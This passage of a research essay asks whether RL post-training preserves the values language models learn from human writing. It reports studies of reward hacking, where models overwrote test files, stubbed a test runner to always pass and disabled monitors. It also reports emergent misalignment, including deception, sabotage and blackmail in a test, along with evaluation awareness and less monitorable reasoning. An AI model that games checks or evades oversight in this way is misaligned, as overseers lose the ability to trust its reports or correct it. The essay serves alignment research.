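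A final RL stage then trained the model to be helpful and harmless. If R1 reasons in readable prose, this may be because its developers retrained it to do so after RL had damaged the habit. Someone who compared only the base model and the finished R1 might wrongly conclude that RL had preserved the habit.

### Evaluation awareness and less readable reasoning

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental RL run at OpenAI. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which researchers usually detect from remarks in its written reasoning.

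Both figures come from the same run, so this case isolates RL better than a comparison of two released models does. However, it shows only that a behavior became more common, not what the model lost. The behavior was already present at a low rate, and RL may have amplified it, as it can amplify a rare but successful way of solving a problem. Laubrock cites a 2026 study by Heidari and colleagues, who found that one base model already represented whether it was being evaluated, and that SFT strengthened this representation. SFT can therefore increase evaluation awareness too.

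Longer reasoning would also give a model more chances to mention a test. But if the chance per token stayed the same, the reasoning would have to be about 11 times longer to raise the rate from 2% to 20.6%. Length alone is therefore less likely to explain this increase than it would be to explain a small one.

These percentages do set a minimum for how far the model moved. If they are shares of responses to the same prompts, the tuned-to-base KL between the start and end of the run was at least

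0.206 ln(0.206/0.02) + 0.794 ln(0.794/0.98) ≈ 0.31 nats.

This is a weak limit. The model's other behavior could have stayed almost the same, or changed so much that the true figure is a hundred times higher. Evaluation awareness also makes retention harder to measure, because a model that recognizes a test may show more of its earlier behavior during the test than elsewhere.

In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the monitorability of the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had decreased. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can tell from the written reasoning what a model is doing and why. Astra's reasoning may have drifted away from ordinary human language, as in R1-Zero, which would be a loss of prior behavior. The model may instead write down less of its reasoning because it can do more without writing, or it may have learned to leave certain things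 out. These would be new abilities or habits, and they could develop without changing the model's ordinary language. The statement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, or whether the cause was RL or another difference between Astra and earlier models.

### The missing measurements

Reports on commercial models can't establish how much prior behavior survives RL. OpenAI has not released the base models behind its products, so outsiders can't test what those models did before SFT and RL. Developers also alternate between the two methods, which makes it hard to attribute a change to either. Training can introduce new behaviors, some of them harmful, as when models that learn to cheat on rewards also become misaligned in other ways. These are much easier to notice in a finished model than the loss of an old behavior, which is hard to detect without the earlier model for comparison.

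No lab has published the KL divergence between a frontier model and its starting model. Estimating it requires access to both models, but a lab could publish the estimate without releasing either. For the estimate to be informative about human priors, the prompts would have to include ordinary conversation, advice and moral questions as well as the RL training tasks.

The lab would also need to measure drift after each training stage, because a single total can't show which method caused it. The order of the stages would still affect the result, as the Olmo models show, so separating the methods' effects would require a controlled comparison like those on smaller models. Outside researchers could already measure R1-Zero's drift, since DeepSeek has released both that model and its base. They could measure the Olmo models' drift after every stage, though these models are far smaller than the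 ones companies train with the most RL.

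## Whether retained skills show retained human values

The argument from retention to human priors holds only if RL preserves a model's values as well as its skills, but the forgetting experiments mostly tested skills. The few studies that track opinions or conduct across training stages suggest that SFT sets most of a model's expressed values, and that later training usually changes them less unless its reward favors a change. Experiments on cheating also complicate the argument, because the human prior includes liars and villains, which means a model can turn harmful while staying humanlike.

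### What the benchmarks measured

Shenfeld and colleagues used six benchmarks to measure what their language models had forgotten.

| Benchmark | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that tempt people into common misconceptions |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects |
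| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check |
| Winogrande | Work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to |
| HumanEval | Write short computer programs |

A model could keep all six scores and still become more willing to deceive the people it works for. None of these tests gives it a reason to lie or a long task where it could cut corners.

TruthfulQA, the benchmark that sounds most like a test of values, checks whether answers are true, which a model can get right without caring about honesty. It is also an odd measure of the human prior. Its questions target mistakes that people repeat in writing, so a model that copied human writers more faithfully would score lower.

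HellaSwag and Winogrande come closer to testing human common sense, since they require some knowledge of how people usually behave. A model needs that knowledge both to help people and to manipulate them.

Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but published only an average over the five tasks not used in training. Their larger Llama model lost 3.4 points on average after GRPO on IFEval. This could mean a 17-point loss on one safety dataset and no change on the other four tasks, or small losses on all five. Cheng and colleagues reported safety separately, so their results show that their Qwen model's WildGuardTest score fell by 7.7 points.

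### How a small average can hide a large change

KL divergence has the same weakness when researchers average it over prompts. Suppose that training raises the probability of one response from 1% to 99% on one prompt in a hundred, and that nothing changes on the other 99. On the affected prompt, the base-to-tuned KL is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.99) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.50 nats,

but the average over all hundred prompts is only 0.045. The smallest KL that Chen and colleagues measured for any of their runs was 0.4, about nine times as large, and that model had forgotten almost nothing. If the one affected prompt is the only one that poses a moral choice, the model now makes the opposite choice nearly every time, and the average barely registers it.

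Changes in rare behavior are even harder to detect. Suppose a model takes some harmful action in one decision out of 10,000, and training raises this to one in 100. The base-to-tuned KL is only about 0.0095 nats per decision. In a task with 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one harmful action rises from 1% to 63%, while the KL for the whole task stays under 1 nat. By comparison, GRPO on the Countdown puzzles produced KLs of 35 and 71 nats in Chen and colleagues' two smaller models, with almost no forgetting. Short question-and-answer tests would rarely catch such a change in rare behavior, but it would matter a great deal in an agent that works for hours.

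### Opinions tracked through post-training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured expressed values directly at many points during training. It treats a value as the stance a model takes on a disputed topic. Its test adapts prompts by people in 75 countries into 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion.

A model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic, and the team averages these probabilities over the topic's questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 92% of them. The drift for a stance is its average probability after a training stage minus its average probability before it.

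In one study, researchers applied SFT to four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions with answers. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model became 38 points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, and most of that change happened in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, it became only one point more likely to give a neutral answer and 15 points more likely to give a supportive one.

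The models largely picked up the stances of their training examples, even though neither WildChat nor Alpaca was meant to teach opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU, HellaSwag, GPQA and PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and saw no decline. Shenfeld and colleagues used two of these benchmarks to measure forgetting. A model can therefore keep its scores while its opinions move by tens of points. This result comes from SFT and doesn't show that RL has the same effect, but it does mean that retained values can't be inferred from retained skills.

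The team then continued training with PPO, DPO and SimPO, using human or AI preferences between answers. Only PPO samples responses from the current model, and it also penalizes KL divergence from the SFT model. The table shows how training with each method on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, changed the models' stances. Each cell gives the change in support, neutrality and opposition, in percentage points.

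| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 / −5 / +1 | +7 / −13 / +6 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +11 / −10 / 0 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate change | +20 / −18 / −1 | +1 / −10 / +10 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these drifts as minimal. That description fits abortion better than climate change, where PPO raised support by 20 points, more than SFT on Alpaca had raised the Llama model's support on immigration. On all three topics, PPO moved the models from neutrality toward support.

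Such a shift could produce very little KL divergence, the measure that the forgetting studies use. If a model's share of supportive answers rises from 40% to 60%, and the answers otherwise keep their relative probabilities, the divergence on those prompts is only 0.08 nats.

The team suspected that the drifts were limited because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly express similar opinions and differ in tone or length. They tested this with a new dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer written by a language model. PPO training that favored support for immigration left the Llama model's support unchanged, and training that favored opposition lowered it by only two points. DPO strongly amplified a stance that SFT had already made common, but moved the model only partway toward one that SFT had made rare. SimPO had a smaller effect.

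The PPO result is encouraging for retention because a reward that openly favored an opinion failed to instill it. But Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. RL without a KL penalty, such as Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, may not be as stable.

PPO preserved the stances that the SFT examples had just taught, rather than those of the human prior. For WildChat, those examples came from another AI model.

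Most earlier work compared finished models with opinion polls, so it couldn't show when a model's opinions changed during training. Bhatia and colleagues' method tracks those changes, but it covers only answers of up to 256 tokens on public controversies. It doesn't test how a model acts, and the study includes no RL on mathematics or code.

### Refusals and conduct in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update, covers larger models and more kinds of behavior. It compares the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, whose training included later stages such as RL, with versions trained only through pretraining and SFT on the usual Gemini data.

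The comparison covers four areas:

- Ethical dilemmas, with a count of how often each model made the wrong choice and how often it recognized a test
- Refusals, both of harmless requests that look harmful and of harmful ones
- Cheating on a programming task, where a script that the model can't edit times its solution
- Behavior on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users

The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly across these tests, which surprised the team. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related properties, but cautioned that other model families or future versions of Gemini may differ.

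These results suggest that a full post-training process with RL need not weaken refusals. The safety score of Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model did fall by 7.7 points, but that model went straight from pretraining to RL on mathematics. It had no SFT stage to teach it how to handle harmful requests, which may have made its safety score more likely to fall.

The Gemini result is weaker evidence about human priors than about refusals. It comes from comparing two finished models, so it doesn't measure how much of the pretrained model's character SFT had already replaced. And if earlier Gemini models wrote some of the SFT examples, SFT could pass on habits those models learned through RL. Two models can also have similar overall rates but refuse or cheat in different situations.

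*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up from the same Google DeepMind team, examines three traits of the SFT-only Gemini models that other developers' models don't share: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait, so a model's character isn't simply a copy of the visible behavior in its examples. The team discusses seven possible reasons why filtering fails. Negative emotion and blackmail are common in human writing, but this doesn't establish that the models learned them from it.

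### Villains in the pretraining text

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause. They produced the same effect with SFT on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a subject such as health, law or car repair. After GPT-4o was trained on bad car advice, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

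Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with RL. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a version of it without safety training, using another model as a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Both became more misaligned, and the version without safety training became much more so. When they used SFT on GPT-4o, whether the model had prior safety training made no clear difference. They suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more under RL because RL trains on what the model itself writes.

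They also found the RL result informative because a reward is a single number, which carries much less information about how a bad adviser talks than SFT examples do. If that is enough to make a model broadly malicious, the model probably already had some representation of malice that training could bring out.

To find it, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activity from GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features, and compared feature activity before and after training on bad advice. Then they strengthened or weakened individual features and saw how the model's answers changed.

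Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others activate on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

They propose the following explanation:

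1. During pretraining, the model learns to write as many kinds of character, including bad ones.
2. Training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because this makes the bad advice more probable.
3. Those characters also lie, threaten and break laws, so the model does these things in other situations.

The reasoning models' written reasoning gave some evidence of the same process. After RL that rewarded bad answers, o3-mini sometimes referred in its reasoning to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT". The case for this mechanism is weaker under RL, because the feature experiments in the main study used GPT-4o models trained with SFT.

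*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open models. Among one million web documents from an open pretraining collection, those that best matched the features were stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Training on bad examples also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. However, the paper concludes that similar subject matter alone is not enough to induce emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing of model-written text also matters.

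In these experiments, the prior learned from human writing persisted and caused the harm. The model could still play villains, and it retained the association in human writing between giving harmful advice and being a bad person. Training on bad car advice changed which character the model played. Without that association, there would have been no reason for this training to affect answers about money.

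The model's character was also easy to change back. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model they had trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. Some other misaligned behaviors had not fully returned to normal after further training. If so few examples can switch the character, knowing that a model retains many humanlike tendencies doesn't tell us much about which ones it will show to users.

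Behavioral tests can miss the start of such a switch. When 5% of the examples contained bad code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was more active, but the model scored 0% on the misalignment test. The score rose only when bad examples made up a quarter or more of the data. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems also scored 0%, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and in other tests it deceived people and undermined oversight more often.

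### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating the grader, is a more realistic cause of the same problem than training on deliberately bad advice, because it can happen when developers only want working code.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about some cheats, mostly by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then used RL to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process that allowed those cheats. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to pretend to share its developers' goals, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage work. After safety training on ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent.

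Two teams tried similar training on open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the Anthropic experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Yudelson and Ivanov left out the synthetic documents in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, so their models had to find the cheats by themselves. The table draws on Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of all three studies.

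| Study | Models | Knowledge of the cheats | What spread beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic's own | Synthetic documents before RL | Strong misalignment across all tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7B, 32B), GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | Synthetic documents before RL | Some, mainly disabling monitors and framing a colleague, but not in every run |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Found during RL | Almost nothing |

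Yudelson and Ivanov's models became skilled at cheating. They overwrote test files, copied the expected answers and, in one case, replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The models also cheated more on tasks unlike those in training, including a chess game against a strong program.

However, both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests of misaligned conduct before and after RL, except that Kimi sometimes disabled monitors at both points. The researchers also found no change in character when they talked with the models or ran a broad automated audit of GPT-OSS. They think the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, but that their character stayed the same.

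The difference between the studies probably doesn't come from the models alone, because both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them by SFT on bad examples. One explanation they consider is that synthetic documents about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait of a malicious character, so that learning to cheat also strengthens the character. A model that discovers individual tricks by chance may not learn this connection.

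One of Anthropic's remedies, inoculation prompting, supports this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappears. The reward is the same with or without this prompt, so the wider misbehavior must depend on what cheating implies about the cheater, which the model could have learned from human writing.

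Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse, telling their models partway through training that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, and showed no broader misalignment. This counts somewhat against the explanation, but the models never mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, so they may have learned to ignore it.

The OpenAI and Anthropic results therefore look like selection from a human prior that is still there. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment, RL added a habit and left the rest of the character mostly unchanged. None of these studies shows the prior weakening, but none was designed to detect that. They test for malice, and a model could lose its patience or sense of humor without becoming malicious.

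### The case that human values survive

Marks and colleagues offer the fullest argument that retained skills show retained human values. They compare the model to an actor or author and the assistant to one of its characters. If post-training mostly refines that character, the assistant's behavior should remain understandable in human terms.

Marks and colleagues point to humanlike behavior that nobody deliberately taught. Models often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, and Anthropic's model Claude once told employees that it would deliver snacks in person wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues also recommend adding stories about good AI systems to the training data, which would make little sense if later training replaced the characters that a model learns from text.

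The theory of RL offers further support, although it isn't about values. RL selects from responses that the model already produces and, with a KL penalty, preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded ones. A mathematics grader doesn't score how the model comforts a grieving friend, so it doesn't directly reward any change in that behavior.

Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment is good evidence for this side. They rewarded cheating heavily, used no KL penalty, and still found the models' character almost unchanged. The Gemini comparison supports the same conclusion on a larger scale.

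The weak point is the condition that the responses earn the same reward. Suppose a model faces a task it can't solve. It admits this 90% of the time and fakes a solution 10% of the time, and half of the fakes pass the grader. Only passing solutions earn the reward, so 5% of responses do. Among policies that always earn the reward, even the one closest to the starting model never admits failure. Its KL divergence from the starting model is −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 nats, the same as the minimum needed to always solve a mathematics problem that the model initially solved 5% of the time.

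If the grader had rewarded honest admissions equally, the closest policy would have been 0.05 nats away and would have admitted failure about 95% of the time. Staying close to the starting model therefore preserves honesty under one reward and eliminates it under the other. Researchers can't tell from KL whether a model has learned a skill or lost a human value, so they need to know which behavior the grader rewards.

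### The case that RL wears them away

Steven Byrnes's argument that RL dilutes the niceness a model gets from imitation depends on how much RL there is. Ajeya Cotra makes a more specific prediction, which Yudelson and Ivanov set out to test. In their summary, intense RL would make powerful models strongly goal-directed, with goals their developers never intended. Such a model could keep its knowledge of human values and its ability to talk like a decent person, and use both to pursue those goals.

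Sceptics can also point to behavior that rewards favor but people would find strange. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of languages is a mild example, since the reward didn't discourage it. Long agentic tasks may produce stronger examples. Human writing contains many honest accountants and careful engineers, but few workers who run as a thousand copies at once or can rewrite the program that checks their work. In such situations, the prior learned from human writing is vague, and the reward may have more influence over the model's behavior.

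Defenders of the persona account can reply that a model facing an unfamiliar task will fall back on the nearest human character, as people do in unprecedented situations. The cheating experiments offer some support, because GPT-OSS described what it was doing in an ordinary human phrase. But the nearest character might be a cheat, so on this view the difficulty of unfamiliar tasks is a reason to add better examples to the training text, as Marks and colleagues recommend.

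Yudelson and Ivanov found little sign of the strong goals that Cotra predicts. Their trained models often tried one trick in a new environment and then gave up, even where a few more minutes of searching would have revealed a way to a high score. A model whose main goal was reward would have kept looking. The researchers note, though, that part of the reason may be that the models weren't capable enough to learn to seek reward consistently, even though training would have rewarded it.

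The two accounts predict different behavior when no reward is apparent. If RL has given a model a goal of its own, that goal should still influence its behavior, whereas a model that has only learned tricks should behave as it did before RL. Yudelson and Ivanov saw almost no undesired behavior in tests without a clear or guessable reward. However, they used mostly software tasks, and they can't rule out that a longer or better-tuned run would have produced a model that sought reward more consistently.
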